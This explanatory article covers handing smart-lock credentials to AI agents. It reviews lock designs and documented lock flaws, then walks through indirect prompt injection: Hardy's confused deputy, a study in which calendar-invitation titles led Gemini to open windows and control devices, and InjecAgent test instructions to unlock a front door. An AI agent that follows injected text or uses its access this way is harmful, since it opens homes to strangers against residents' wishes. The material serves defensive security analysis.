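# Delegating physical access credentials to AI agents safely

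## How an electronic lock opens and what an AI agent would hold

Delegating physical access to an AI agent means giving software the means to open a real door on a person's behalf. An agent here is a large language model that carries out tasks by calling other programs. It receives a credential, which is whatever a lock, or the online service behind the lock, accepts as proof that it may grant a request. Keypad codes, digital keys on phones, and logins are all credentials. So are tokens, which are pieces of data that a service issues to represent a permission and that a program presents with each request. Lending a key has long carried the risk of losing control of it. Lending one to an agent adds a newer risk, because language models sometimes misread what people want and an agent acts on its misreading.

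An electronic lock is mostly ordinary hardware. In *Smart Locks*, Ho, Leung and colleagues examined the designs of five home products in 2016 and found the same three components in each: a deadbolt with electronics added, a mobile device that can control it, and a web server run by the manufacturer. All five kept a keyhole on the outside and could still be turned by hand from the inside. The products differed in the path a request takes to the bolt and in which computer along that path decides whether to grant it.

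### An invented errand

Suppose a resident wants an agent to let a cleaner in at the front door on Tuesdays between 10:00 and 12:00, with at most two unlocks per visit, the second for the trip to the bins. A grant is the part of the resident's authority that passes to the agent, together with its conditions. The limits within the grant are its scope. Here, the agent may unlock the front door only for this cleaner, during those two hours, and at most twice per visit. It may not unlock the garage or change the settings.

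| Party | Part in the errand | What the party holds |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | Makes the grant | The owner's account for the lock |
| Agent | Reads the cleaner's message and requests the unlock | Depends on the set-up |
| Platform | Smart-home software between agent and lock | A working connection to the lock or to its maker's service |
| Lock maker | Runs the cloud service behind the lock | The list of users and, often, their schedules |
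| Cleaner | Asks to come in | Perhaps a keypad code, perhaps nothing |
| Stranger | Has no right to enter, but may stand at the door or send a message that the agent reads | Nothing |

Much of this errand doesn't need an agent. The locks that Ho and colleagues studied already offered a "recurring guest" key, which works only in a fixed weekly window. Their example is a babysitter who comes on weekday afternoons. An agent is useful when the cleaner is late, swaps days or has forgotten the code, but those cases also require judgement.

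### Three routes to the bolt

The keypad is the most direct way to open the lock. On the Nest × Yale lock, Google stores encrypted passcodes on the lock itself, and the keypad sends nothing by radio, so the lock can check a code even when the internet is down. Each person has a separate passcode, and the app keeps ten days of history showing which passcode was used, but not who typed it.

Even here, part of the decision may be made elsewhere. According to Allegion's *Will Scheduled Codes in the Schlage Home App Work*, a support note for another brand of lock, the schedules for timed codes are stored in the Schlage cloud, and a lock that loses Wi-Fi accepts only the codes that were active when it disconnected. If the connection failed on Monday night, the hypothetical cleaner's code would not work on Tuesday. If it failed at 11:00 on Tuesday, the code would apparently keep working past noon.

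A phone within Bluetooth range offers a second route. Four of the five locks in *Smart Locks* had no internet connection of their own and relied on the user's phone to carry messages to and from the maker's server. The design saves battery and manufacturing cost, and it remains common. Zhou, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Perils and Mitigation of Security Risks of Cooperation in Mobile-as-a-Gateway IoT*, studied ten such devices, most of them locks, and reconstructed what happens when a new user's phone first meets a Kwikset Aura lock:

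1. The app asks the lock for a challenge, and the lock answers with a random string.
2. The app forwards the string to Kwikset's cloud.
3. The cloud looks up whether this user has permission. If so, it returns the string with a cryptographic signature.
4. The app hands the signature to the lock, which verifies that it came from the cloud.
5. Lock and phone form a lasting Bluetooth pairing, and from then on the phone can operate the lock without repeating the exchange.

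So the lock relies on the cloud to check the person and itself checks only the cloud's signature. After the fifth step, it checks only whether it has paired with the phone. If the resident later changes the permission at the cloud, that change has to reach the lock some other way. The makers have a decent reason for this arrangement. All ten devices let some users in without an internet connection, because otherwise a server failure could lock residents out of their homes.

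The third route always goes through the maker's cloud. Lockitron, the one lock in the 2016 group with built-in Wi-Fi, worked this way. The user's app contacted Lockitron's server, which checked whether that user was allowed to make the request and then sent the command over a connection the lock had opened during installation. Ho and colleagues point out that legitimate users may be locked out when the server is unreachable.

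A smart-home platform can add another checkpoint. *Sovereign* (2020) describes how an application on SmartThings, a platform that connects devices from many makers, must obtain a token from the SmartThings cloud before it can reach anything in the home. It gets the token through OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorize one service to act on another without sharing a password. *Distributed Authorization in Vanadium* (2016) criticizes the pattern of making a global service, often the lock maker's, the authority on every credential for a lock, because a resident with no internet connection then cannot share a key with a visitor. An agent, though, usually has to go through the cloud, since a model running in a data centre cannot press the keypad or use a radio near the door. It can send a remote command, or create a code and pass it to the cleaner.

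### Who is asking, and what they may do

Checking a request involves authentication, which establishes who or what is making it, and authorization, which decides whether that party may do what it asks. A correct password authenticates the requester but doesn't establish that the request is authorized. Many problems with delegated keys come from treating the two checks as one.

Zhou and colleagues describe separate access models for the cloud and the lock. The cloud's model has five elements: a user's identity (such as an email address), the methods for authenticating that user, the user's role, the permissions that go with it, and the delegation relations, meaning who gave access to whom. The lock's model has two: a secret credential and some attributes attached to it. The lock therefore opens for a valid credential, but it may have no record of the user's name or of the fact that one guest's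 permission came from another guest.

If an agent signs in with the resident's account, the cloud authenticates it as the resident and authorizes it to do everything the resident may do. None of the seven elements marks the request as coming from software. A separate identity for the agent would help, but the available roles don't suit the errand well. *Smart Locks* lists owner, resident, recurring guest and temporary guest. Google's lock has two levels: "Full Access", which covers the app and the keypad, and "Home Entry Only", which provides only a passcode. Neither list has a role limited to unlocking one door remotely, twice, on a Tuesday morning.

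### From a sentence to a tool call

A language model produces text, so it needs a tool to affect anything beyond the conversation. A tool is a named operation that another program carries out using a fixed set of inputs. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that a Claude model "never runs anything on its own". The model emits a structured request, the developer's code or Anthropic's servers run the operation, and the result comes back into the conversation.

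Suppose the cleaner writes that she is outside. The agent's model has the message, the resident's instructions and a list of tools in front of it, and it writes out a request to unlock the front door. Home Assistant's *Unlock lock* shows what such a request contains in practice. Home Assistant is a home-automation program that people can run on a small computer of their own, and its unlock command has an action, a target, and a code if the lock demands one. The target may be a single lock. It may also be a room, a floor or a label, in which case the command goes to every matching lock. (Releasing the latch, so that the door is ready to push, is a separate command on locks that support it.)

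The command has no field for the cleaner, Tuesday, or the count of two. Those conditions exist only in the resident's sentence and the model's interpretation of it, unless another program stores and applies them.

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface to outside tools and data. Its July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own reading of the context. The specification recommends that application developers always let a human refuse a call, but the protocol does not prescribe how to involve the user.

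Agents can hold very different kinds of credentials. The crudest is a door code typed into the chat or the standing instructions. This puts the code in the model's context, so the model can repeat it wherever it writes. A login gives broader access, since anyone signed in as the resident can usually change settings as well as open doors.

A token avoids sharing the password. *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup* (Bhutani, 2026) describes making a long-lived access token and pasting it into the settings file of the Claude desktop app. The app presents the token, so the secret need not appear in the conversation. But a token allows whatever its permissions allow, and Bhutani describes this one as permanent, with administrative controls. In the last arrangement, the agent holds no secret. It uses a tool to send requests to a broker (software between the agent and the lock), which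 keeps the credential and approves or refuses each request. The agent cannot leak the credential, but it can still ask to open the wrong door at the wrong time, and whether the door opens then depends on what the broker checks.

### What connects agents to doors in autumn 2026

Home Assistant offers the most direct connection. Its *Model Context Protocol* describes a set-up in which a resident signs in through OAuth, and Claude or ChatGPT can then use the home's tools. One built-in set of tools controls only the devices that the resident has exposed to voice assistants. Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* explains that the exposure step is meant to keep voice commands from operating locks and garage doors by accident. The other set can read everything and perform any action. A new installation offers both sets, requires an administrator's account, and leaves the read-only option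 off. A resident who accepts these defaults lets the agent operate any connected lock, even one they never exposed. Claude asks before using a tool unless the user has told it to stop asking.

Google opened its own platform later and more cautiously, announcing Home MCP on 16 September 2026. Any agent that can call MCP tools can connect (Li, 2026, *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude, OpenClaw, & more control your smart home*). Early access covers US subscribers to a $20-a-month plan, and agents still cannot unlock doors (Constantin, 2026, *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents*). Google warns in its documentation that a connected agent may produce "unexpected or even undesired behaviour".

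In its release notes of 27 May, Google (2026) introduced automations for its own assistant, Gemini for Home, that start when a camera detects an event the resident has described in ordinary words, such as "Amazon delivery" or "Kids walk up to door". The automations are offered for a home's other smart devices generally, and the notes do not mention locks. The new feature is that a model's interpretation of a picture triggers the devices, without anyone making a request at that moment.

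Alexa+, Amazon's assistant, is available to all customers in the United States and Canada. Amazon (2025, updated July 2026) describes how the assistant controls home devices and books services through "experts", which are bundles of software and instructions for particular kinds of task. The article's examples of home devices include lights and robot vacuums but no locks. In another example, which would require someone to let a repairer in, the assistant finds a repair service for a broken oven, signs in and arranges the visit without supervision.

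In commercial buildings, the published uses involve oversight more than entry. Brivo, which sells access-control systems, launched an MCP server in October 2026. SecurityInfoWatch's *Brivo Introduces MCP Server for Security System Integrators* (2026) says installation firms can use it to analyse customer accounts and monitor equipment through AI assistants. SecurityInfoWatch's *How AI Is Rewriting the Economics of Physical Security* (2026) goes further, presenting agents as increasingly operating security platforms through their programming interfaces.

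Personal agents such as OpenClaw, which work through whatever accounts and tools their users connect, can reach the lock through any of these platforms. *Childproofing the Control Plane*, an essay from February 2026, considers connecting OpenClaw to Home Assistant, which would give the agent access to door locks, garage doors, alarms and cameras as well as lights. The essay points out that the instruction "Let the delivery person in" doesn't specify which door to open, for how long, under what conditions, or what record to keep afterwards. Its author had not yet built the combination, so the essay is evidence about the design problem but not about how often such an agent would make mistakes.

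### Locking again does not undo an entry

An agent can correct turning on the wrong lamp by switching it off, but relocking a door doesn't remove a person who walked in while it was unlocked and may now be inside with the family. Some digital actions, such as sending an email, are also hard to undo. With a door, however, a correction may help only if it comes within seconds, and a notification or log entry can easily arrive too late.

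Ho and colleagues' security goal for a smart lock is that it should lock or unlock only when an authorized user intends it to. Credentials help establish that the user is authorized. The user's intention is harder to establish when a model has to interpret a written request and turn it into a tool call. If the hypothetical agent mistakes a stranger for the cleaner at 10:40 on a Tuesday, the credential is still genuine, and the request still meets every limit on door, day, hour and number of uses.

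## Checking what the lock itself will enforce

The limits on the cleaner's visit work only if the lock, or the service behind it, enforces them. A limit that a resident sets in an app may never reach the lock, and a permission they approve may cover more than its name suggests. Researchers have been documenting such gaps in home locks, garage openers and hotel doors for about ten years. The flaws below have nothing to do with language models, but they still apply when an agent uses the lock, so they are worth checking for before delegating.

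### Keys that outlive their withdrawal

Ho and colleagues tested four phone-dependent locks. When an owner revoked a guest's digital key, the server sent the change to the guest's own phone. If that phone was offline, the message never arrived and the lock kept accepting the key. The researchers could evade revocation this way on all four locks, although on Okidokeys the opportunity was sometimes brief.

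On the Danalock, a revoked guest kept access even after other members of the household had used the door, because the server did not send the revocation through their phones. The app and the website still displayed a message that the revocation had succeeded. The lock also stored no log and relied on each phone to report what it had done, so an offline phone left no trace in the owner's history.

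Ho and colleagues proposed a fix that would still let residents in during a server failure. The server would sign and number each version of the user list, and every phone that came to the door with an internet connection would deliver the latest version to the lock. A dismissed guest would then lose access the next time any honest user opened the door. The lock would also keep its own log entries until the server acknowledged them. Lockitron avoided the problem because its server checked every request.

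These results concern products on sale by 2016, and the makers may well have changed them since. The false confirmation applies most directly to agents. If the cleaner leaves the job and the resident asks the agent to remove the cleaner's key, the agent reads the cloud's reply and reports success, but it can't check the lock any better than the resident could.

### Timed codes and doors that open unasked

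A lock that enforces a time limit offline has to rely on its own clock. At the security conference DEF CON in 2026, Zhenghan Wang and Yang Liu presented research on TTLock smart locks under a title that calls the locks' time management an illusion. *Hacking TTLock smart locks using Bluetooth and time* (Laskov, 2026) reports that their findings include default keys built into the product and attacks on the lock's local time. The work started from a statement that a keypad password could be used only once. Laskov's short summary gives no count of affected locks and identifies no repaired version, so it shows what kind of flaw to ask about but not which locks have it. In the invented errand, a cleaner's code that should stop at noon would stop when the lock's clock reached noon. If someone could change that clock, the code could work outside its two-hour window.

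Some locks also unlock without any request. The August and Danalock products that Ho and colleagues examined could open automatically when an authorized phone returned to within 50 metres of home and then came into Bluetooth range. This feature is based on the assumption that a person coming home wants to use the door with the lock on it. The researchers fitted an August lock to a back door, then left the area and came home through the front door ten times. The back door unlocked every time.

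The Kevo lock instead opened at a touch if an authorized phone was nearby and outside the house. It refused all sixty attempts with the phone inside an ordinary apartment. But where part of the home projected beyond the door, the lock registered a phone in that part as outside, and all ten attempts succeeded. If a resident allows an agent two unlocks per visit but leaves a feature like this on, the feature can also unlock the door, and the agent's count will not include those unlocks.

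### Permissions broader than their names

The platform between the agent and the lock may also grant too much access. *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) examined the source code of 499 SmartThings apps and 132 pieces of device software, and compared the capabilities each app had with those its code used.

The researchers found two reasons why apps had more access than they needed. First, SmartThings bundled commands together, so an app that automatically locked the door at night could also unlock it. As a result, at least 276 apps (55%) had access to commands or readings they did not use. Second, when SmartThings connected an app to a lock that the user had selected for any purpose, it let the app use every function of that lock, including functions the app had never requested. This affected 213 apps (43%), and developers could not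 avoid it. Fixing the problem later would be harder because 68 apps already relied on the unrequested access and would break if the permissions were tightened.

The most serious consequence involved door codes. When a user set a new code, the SmartThings software for a common type of lock sent it in plain text to every app with any access to that lock. The researchers wrote a test app that requested permission only to read battery levels, and it could collect the codes. In a separate experiment, they used a stolen access token to add a new code to the lock through an existing app that offered only locking and unlocking. A planted code is worse than a single unwanted unlock because it keeps working after the owner repairs the app, or when the home's hub is offline.

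Fernandes and colleagues showed the battery monitor's installation screens to 22 SmartThings users. Twenty chose to include the door lock, but only three recognized that the app could send out the door codes. The group was small, and it consisted of enthusiasts, who are presumably more likely than most people to spot the problem.

SmartThings learned of the flaws in December 2015 and replied in January that it would strengthen its OAuth tokens by April and leave the other problems for future releases. When the study appeared in May, the company said it had already made a number of updates and that its app approval process had protected customers from harm. *'Smart home' security flaws found in popular system* (2016), the University of Michigan's account, reports that the researchers had checked a few weeks earlier and could still read and reprogram a lock's code. Both statements can be true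 if the company fixed some flaws before others. The percentages describe the app store in July 2015, so they don't measure SmartThings today.

Fernandes and colleagues suggested grouping commands by risk, so that permission to lock a door would not include permission to unlock it. They acknowledged that people find fine-grained permissions hard to understand. For the errand, the useful division is between unlocking the front door and managing its codes. An agent with both powers could exceed its two unlocks by creating a code whose uses nobody counts. Home Assistant's broader set of tools, which can perform any action in the home, raises the same concern.

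### What an ordinary account could command

Even if permissions are set up well on the platform, the lock itself has to check them. In *Technical Advisory* (25 July 2022), Romero, Lorenzo and Del Valle Gil of the security firm NCC Group described eleven flaws in products from Nuki, an Austrian lock maker. The flaw most relevant to delegation is listed as CVE-2022-32507 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

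The affected locks checked who sent a Bluetooth command but not whether that sender was authorized to issue it. A keypad, for example, should only pass on the code that someone types. But the locks also accepted the keypad's credential for the general unlock command, which requires no code. Anyone who obtained that credential could open the door without knowing a code, and could also try to change the administrator's PIN.

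Obtaining the credential required physical access to the keypad's electronics, which a separate flaw had left exposed. This is an obstacle, but a smaller one than it sounds, because keypads are mounted outside the door.

Owners could fix the flaws by updating the Smart Lock 3.0 to version 3.3.5 and the Smart Lock 2.0 to version 2.12.4. NCC Group informed Nuki in April 2022, and the company issued patches in July and notified users through its app, according to SecurityWeek's *Nuki Smart Lock Vulnerabilities Allow Hackers to Open Doors*. The published accounts include the number of flaws and affected versions but omit how many locks were in use and how many owners installed the update.

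Another of the eleven flaws matters to anyone running home-automation software. The Nuki Bridge connects the lock to a home network and accepts requests from other programs there. The bridge received the token for those requests over an unencrypted connection, so another device on the network could copy the token and act as the legitimate program, even if an agent kept its own copy secret.

On 21 November 2026, Rojas (2026) wrote in *A smart lock opens the front door the instant a paired phone* that eleven Nuki flaws let a nearby stranger send an unlock command. The maker and the number of flaws match the NCC Group set, which Nuki patched more than four years ago. Even in 2022, being nearby was not enough. The researchers told SecurityWeek that taking over the lock required access to the home's Wi-Fi network or to Nuki's servers, and that some other attacks required physical access to a device.

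The catalogue's dates may add to the confusion. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-32507* (2024) gives a publication date of 14 May 2024 and a last-modified date of 15 April 2026, but lists the same repaired versions as the original advisory. An owner should compare the lock's version number with the advisory and can ignore the date on the news story.

### One secret for every customer

Customers of Nexx, which sold internet-connected garage controllers, could have been exposed even if they had configured their accounts correctly. *Nexx Smart Home Device*, an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes credentials built into the company's app and device software. Anyone who extracted them could access the server that carried commands and operate any customer's garage door. CISA rated this flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The service also did not properly check who owned a device,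 so it would carry out requests for devices that belonged to someone else. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *[Control systems] Nexx Smart Home security advisory (AV23-186)* (2023) dates CISA's publication to 4 April 2023.

Entrepreneur reported that Sam Sabetan, the researcher who found the flaws, estimated that they affected more than 40,000 devices and that over 20,000 people had active accounts. Accounts of his demonstration differ. 9to5Google (2023) reported that he could control over 500 devices besides his own. Vice, whose reporters he had contacted, gave a more exact account, in which he could see messages from 558 other devices, with names and email addresses, but sent a test command only to his own door.

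Nexx had known since January and had not replied to Sabetan or CISA. After the story broke, it turned off remote access over the internet while it investigated. Techdirt's *‘Smart’ Garage Door Company Nukes Key Feature After Ignoring Vulnerability For Months* reports that this left customers with Bluetooth only, and that some found their controllers had stopped working. On 7 April the company told customers it would send an update in batches, finishing by 10 April. The message did not describe the flaws, and the CISA advisory names no repaired version. The 10 April date is therefore evidence only of a planned rollout, and there is no published count of how many of the 40,000 devices were repaired.

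A shared secret is a particularly bad fault for delegation because an attacker who has it can send commands without going through the resident's account, so the conditions the resident attached to the agent's grant don't apply. The problem extends beyond cheap home products. CISA's *Kastle Systems Access Control System* reports built-in credentials, and sensitive information stored without encryption, in a system for commercial buildings running firmware from before 1 May 2024. CISA gives the consequence as access to sensitive information, which is less serious than opening doors.

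A credential can also remain on a device after its owner believes it has gone. Rapid7 (2024) examined the app for the Genie Aladdin Connect, a kit that puts an existing garage opener online. A file with account data stayed on the phone after the user logged out and after a restart. Someone who found or stole the phone could potentially recover the data and control the garage. Rapid7 advised users to protect the phone with a PIN, and the maker advised them to update. With an agent, the resident also has to consider the computer it runs on, since logging out of the lock's app on a phone does not affect a token saved on that computer.

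### When the warning changes

Security advisories can also be wrong at first. On 7 March 2024, CISA's *Chirp Systems Chirp Access* (2024) warned of a password built into an app tenants use to enter apartment buildings. It rated the flaw 9.1 and said an attacker could gain unrestricted physical access.

Eight weeks later, CISA's *Chirp Systems Chirp Access (Update C)* (2024) cut the rating to 4.3. The password belonged to a Bluetooth beacon, a small transmitter that lets the app notify people when they are near an entrance. Someone within range could use it to change the beacon's settings and stop those notifications, but not to change the door readers or locks, and tenants could still get in. NVD's *CVE-2024-2197 Detail* (2024), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives the same description and was last modified in April 2026.

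The revision followed comments from the company, but CISA adopted the narrower account in its own advisory. In its *Updated Statement on CISA Advisory ICSA-24-067-01*, Chirp Systems goes somewhat further and says CISA concluded that nothing in Chirp's code could be used to take control of the locks. The advisory supports a more limited conclusion about one password. To fix the flaw, the vulnerability record published by GCVE recommends version 1.26.0 of the app. On the corrected account, this flaw could not open any doors, and a property manager who had replaced the system because of the March warning would have been acting on an error.

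### Repairs that have to reach every door

Nuki could send its update over the internet, but hotels had a much harder job fixing Unsaflok, a set of flaws that Ian Carroll, Lennert Wouters and colleagues found in dormakaba's Saflok keycard locks. Schneier on Security's *Security Vulnerability in Saflok’s RFID-Based Keycard Locks* (2024) reports that the flaws affect 3 million doors at 13,000 properties in 131 countries. Some apartment buildings also use the affected systems.

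The fault lay in how the system derived the keys for its cards and encrypted the data on them. NVD's *CVE-2024-29916 Detail* reports that an attacker with one card from a property, even an expired one, could forge cards that opened other doors there. A hotel might have issued that card for one room and one night, but the expiry date only limited how an honest guest could use it and did not prevent forgery.

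The researchers told dormakaba about the vulnerability in September 2022 and met the company at least fourteen times, according to ASIS International's *Security Vulnerability Allows Attackers Unlock Hotel Rooms*. Upgrades began in November 2023. When the researchers went public in March 2024, hotels had updated or replaced about 36% of the affected locks. For 3 million doors, that leaves roughly 1.9 million unrepaired eighteen months after the first report. Staff had to update or replace every lock, reissue every card and upgrade the front-desk software, and sometimes the lifts and car parks too.

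The 36% figure is now more than two and a half years old, so the present share is probably higher, but any estimate of how much higher would be a guess. In an undated statement, dormakaba says it knows of no case of anyone exploiting the flaws and urges customers who have not scheduled an upgrade to do so. A guest or tenant can't tell by looking whether a lock has been patched, because patched and unpatched locks look the same, according to the researchers' explanation carried by Zeus News. Someone who wants an agent to issue passes for a building with these locks would have to ask the operator for the upgrade record of the particular doors.

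### What European law requires, and from when

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, will legally require several of these repairs. It covers connected products sold in the EU, wherever the maker is based, and includes the maker's cloud service if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. Including cloud services is essential for locks that check permissions in the cloud. The Act classes smart door locks as "important" products, so a maker may assess its own compliance only if it has followed recognized standards, and otherwise needs an outside assessor.

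As adopted in 2024, the Act takes effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This duty also covers products already on the market.

The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Makers may not release a lock with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and must ship it with secure default settings and protection against unauthorized access. They must provide free security updates for at least five years, unless people would normally use the product for less time, and tell buyers when that support ends. They must also give researchers a contact for reporting flaws and deal with those flaws without delay. Nexx's silence would have broken this rule. The design requirements don't cover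 locks sold before that date unless the maker substantially modifies them.

A buyer in December 2026 therefore gets little from the Act beyond the reporting duty, which has a narrow trigger. CISA knew of no public exploitation of the Nexx or Chirp flaws, and dormakaba knew of none for Unsaflok, so on those accounts the 24-hour rule would not have applied to any of them. The Act also doesn't require a lock to support narrow permissions, such as unlocking one door twice on a Tuesday. It requires appropriate access control and lets the maker decide how detailed the permissions are.

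| Incident | Broken assumption | Question for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Phone-connected locks, 2016 | A message confirming revocation means that the lock has stopped accepting the key | How does a withdrawn key reach the lock if the guest's phone is offline? |
| SmartThings apps, 2016 | An app receives only the access it requests | Can I allow unlocking without giving access to the door codes? |
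| Nuki locks, 2022 | A lock that recognizes a sender also checks what that sender may do | Does the lock check every command against the sender's role? |
| Nexx garage controllers, 2023 | A customer's account controls every route to the door | Does each device have its own secret, tied to its owner? |
| Genie garage app, 2024 | Logging out removes the credential | What stays on the phone or computer after I log out? |
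| Chirp Access, 2024 | The first advisory describes the flaw correctly | What can the flaw open, according to the latest revision? |
| Unsaflok hotel locks, 2024 | Once a repair exists, the doors have it | Can the operator show that this particular door has the update? |
| TTLock locks, 2026 | A timed code ends at the hour shown in the app | Which clock ends the code, and who can change it? |

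## When text written by outsiders steers the agent

Even a lock with none of these flaws opens for a valid request, and a stranger with no code, key or account may be able to cause one by writing something the agent reads. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email, a calendar entry or a web page, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The underlying problem is decades older than language models and is easier to see in a program without AI.

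### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file for it to write debugging information to. Tymshare also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so its staff let the compiler write files in the compiler's own directory, where the statistics were kept.

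The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. If the compiler refused to write to any file in that directory, it would also block people with a legitimate reason to write there. If it refused only the billing file by name, somebody would have to update the compiler whenever Tymshare added another sensitive file. The code for the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became dangerous only when staff gave the compiler an extra permission for another purpose.

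Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to specify which one to use for a particular file. He called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone leads to use its legitimate authority for a person who lacks that authority. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both name a resource and grant the right to use it.

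The hypothetical household agent is in the same position as the compiler. The resident has authorized it to unlock the front door, and it acts on text from the cleaner, couriers and anyone else who can send it a message. Its unlock requests carry the resident's authority no matter who wrote the text that prompted them.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The compiler treated the customer's input only as a file name, so the customer could redirect its output but could not make it do a different job. A language model has no such barrier because it receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the results of each tool call as one stream of text.

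A sentence in an email telling the agent to open a door is the same kind of input as the resident's own sentence about the cleaner. Developers label the model's input by origin and train the model to give the user's instructions priority over anything in retrieved material. This training creates a strong tendency to respect the labels, but the tendency sometimes fails, and no other program enforces it as a rule.

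The agent can't ignore every request in outside text, because the errand depends on some of them. When the cleaner, an outsider, writes to ask for the door to be unlocked, the resident wants the agent to act on it. The agent has to accept the message as a sign that the cleaner has arrived, but reject any instruction in it to open the garage too or to forget the limit of two unlocks. Someone who falsely claims to be the cleaner is lying about a fact, and the same lie could fool a human doorkeeper. Injected text can do more, because it can change the task the agent is carrying out.

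Hostile text can also reach the agent while it is doing a task unrelated to the door. If the same agent handles the calendar and the locks, it can read that text when someone asks about the day's appointments.

### A calendar entry that opened the windows

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed that text written by an outsider can steer an assistant in a real home. They attacked Google's Gemini assistants (the web application, the mobile application and Google Assistant) using their own accounts. The attacker in their study knows the victim's email address and sends an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document with hostile text in the title or subject line. The attack takes effect only when the victim asks the assistant about upcoming meetings or recent emails, which many people do several times a day.

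The researchers describe fourteen scenarios and sort them into five classes.

| Class | What goes wrong | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Hostile text changes the assistant's replies in the current conversation | Offensive content, spam, phishing |
| Long-term memory poisoning | The text enters the assistant's saved information and affects later conversations | Disinformation |
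| Tool misuse | The component that read the text misuses its own tools | Deleting or adding calendar events |
| Automatic agent invocation | Text read by one component causes the assistant to use another | Opening windows, turning on a boiler, switching lights |
| Automatic app invocation | The assistant starts other apps on the phone | Downloading a file, locating the user, streaming video of the user, leaking meetings, leaking emails, spreading a worm |

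The researchers claim in the abstract to have demonstrated all fourteen, but the body of the paper supports eleven. They infer the phishing case from their spam experiment and the worm from their email leak, and for disinformation they rely on another researcher's earlier demonstration against Gemini. All three home-device cases were real experiments. In each, the user asked Gemini about upcoming meetings, and Gemini read out a list that included the hostile title, then operated the device after the user's next ordinary reply.

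Google had built the assistant to prevent this. A central model, the orchestrator, plans each task and calls on specialized agents for the calendar, email, home devices and so on. Only the orchestrator may start another agent, and each agent's working context stays private. The calendar agent therefore could not call the home agent.

But the calendar agent had to give its answer to the orchestrator, and the answer included the invitation's title, which contained the instruction. The orchestrator was the only component allowed to start the home agent, and after reading the title, it did. The isolation worked as designed, in that the calendar agent never exceeded its permissions. Like Tymshare's operating system, the home agent received a request from a program entitled to make it.

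Nassi and colleagues did not demonstrate unlocking a door in any of their experiments, though they list locks among the devices that Google's home agent can control and name unlocking doors as something a burglar might want to achieve. They also don't explain why the assistant opened the windows without asking for a PIN, or whether the window controller could have required one. They say only in general terms that Google's protections, which included user confirmations, "were ineffective or weren't deployed" at the time. The study shows that a calendar entry could cause windows to open in a home, but not whether a lock on the same account would have opened the same way.

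### How the study rated the danger

The paper's best-known figure is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. The researchers rated the threats using a scheme adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. A threat's impact is its worst score on the financial, operational, safety and privacy scales. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, and a table combines the two into a risk level.

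By the paper's definitions, the calendar attack scores 3 for needing only a laptop, for being possible at any time, and for taking less than a day to prepare. It scores 2 for expertise, for requiring the attacker to know an email address, and for relying on a common user action. The average is 2.5, and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". Opening the windows received the top rating, critical, because of the privacy impact of someone photographing the resident through an open window. The researchers scored the safety impact, a burglar climbing in, one level lower.

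The researchers' written list has four critical threats, two very high and four high, which makes ten of fourteen, or 71%. The published 73% would fit eleven of fifteen, possibly because the table has separate entries for two ways of starting the video stream. The difference hardly matters. Either figure is a percentage of the threats the researchers chose to list, not of attacks that succeed or users at risk.

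The scheme also rates the operational impact of opening the windows as minor because the user can easily close them again, and one proposed remedy is a button that reverses the assistant's last action. That works for a boiler, but if someone has already entered, relocking the door does not undo the entry.

### What Google repaired

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. According to Google's statement, available in full on the study's website, Gemini now asks for explicit approval before potentially risky operations, including control of devices. Google also said it had improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier, a model trained to filter out malicious instructions. It then reran the original attacks and many variations, and reported that the defences held.

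Google called the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the experiments on its working products. Its statement gives no success rates from before or after the repairs, so the evidence that the repairs work is Google's own account of its internal tests.

The paper gives lower risk ratings, including a drop from critical to medium for the windows. These are the researchers' estimates of the risk with their proposed defences in place, such as stricter limits on one agent triggering another. They are not based on tests of Google's repairs. The researchers assumed that an attacker would then need advanced AI skills, a cluster of specialized processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation.

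With those assumptions, the six likelihood scores become 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2. They average 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which "unlikely" becomes "moderately likely". One extra point on any score would raise the average to 1.33 and return the windows to high risk. So if attackers needed a little less skill or inside knowledge than the researchers assumed, the estimated improvement for the windows would shrink from three risk levels to two.

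The study's attacks also depended on the victim asking a question, but an attack on a product that reads incoming material unprompted doesn't need that step. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an injection to leak data without any action by the user. An agent that watches for the cleaner's messages would have to read them as they arrive, so anyone who could write to the same inbox could attempt the same kind of attack.

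### Locks in an early benchmark

A year earlier, *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) had included locks in a benchmark of this kind. It paired each of 17 ordinary user requests, such as reading a note or a product review, with each of 62 hostile instructions that the result might contain, for a total of 1,054 test cases. Ten of the 62 instructions were meant to cause physical harm. One was to unlock the user's front door, and another was to grant an outsider permanent access to an August smart lock.

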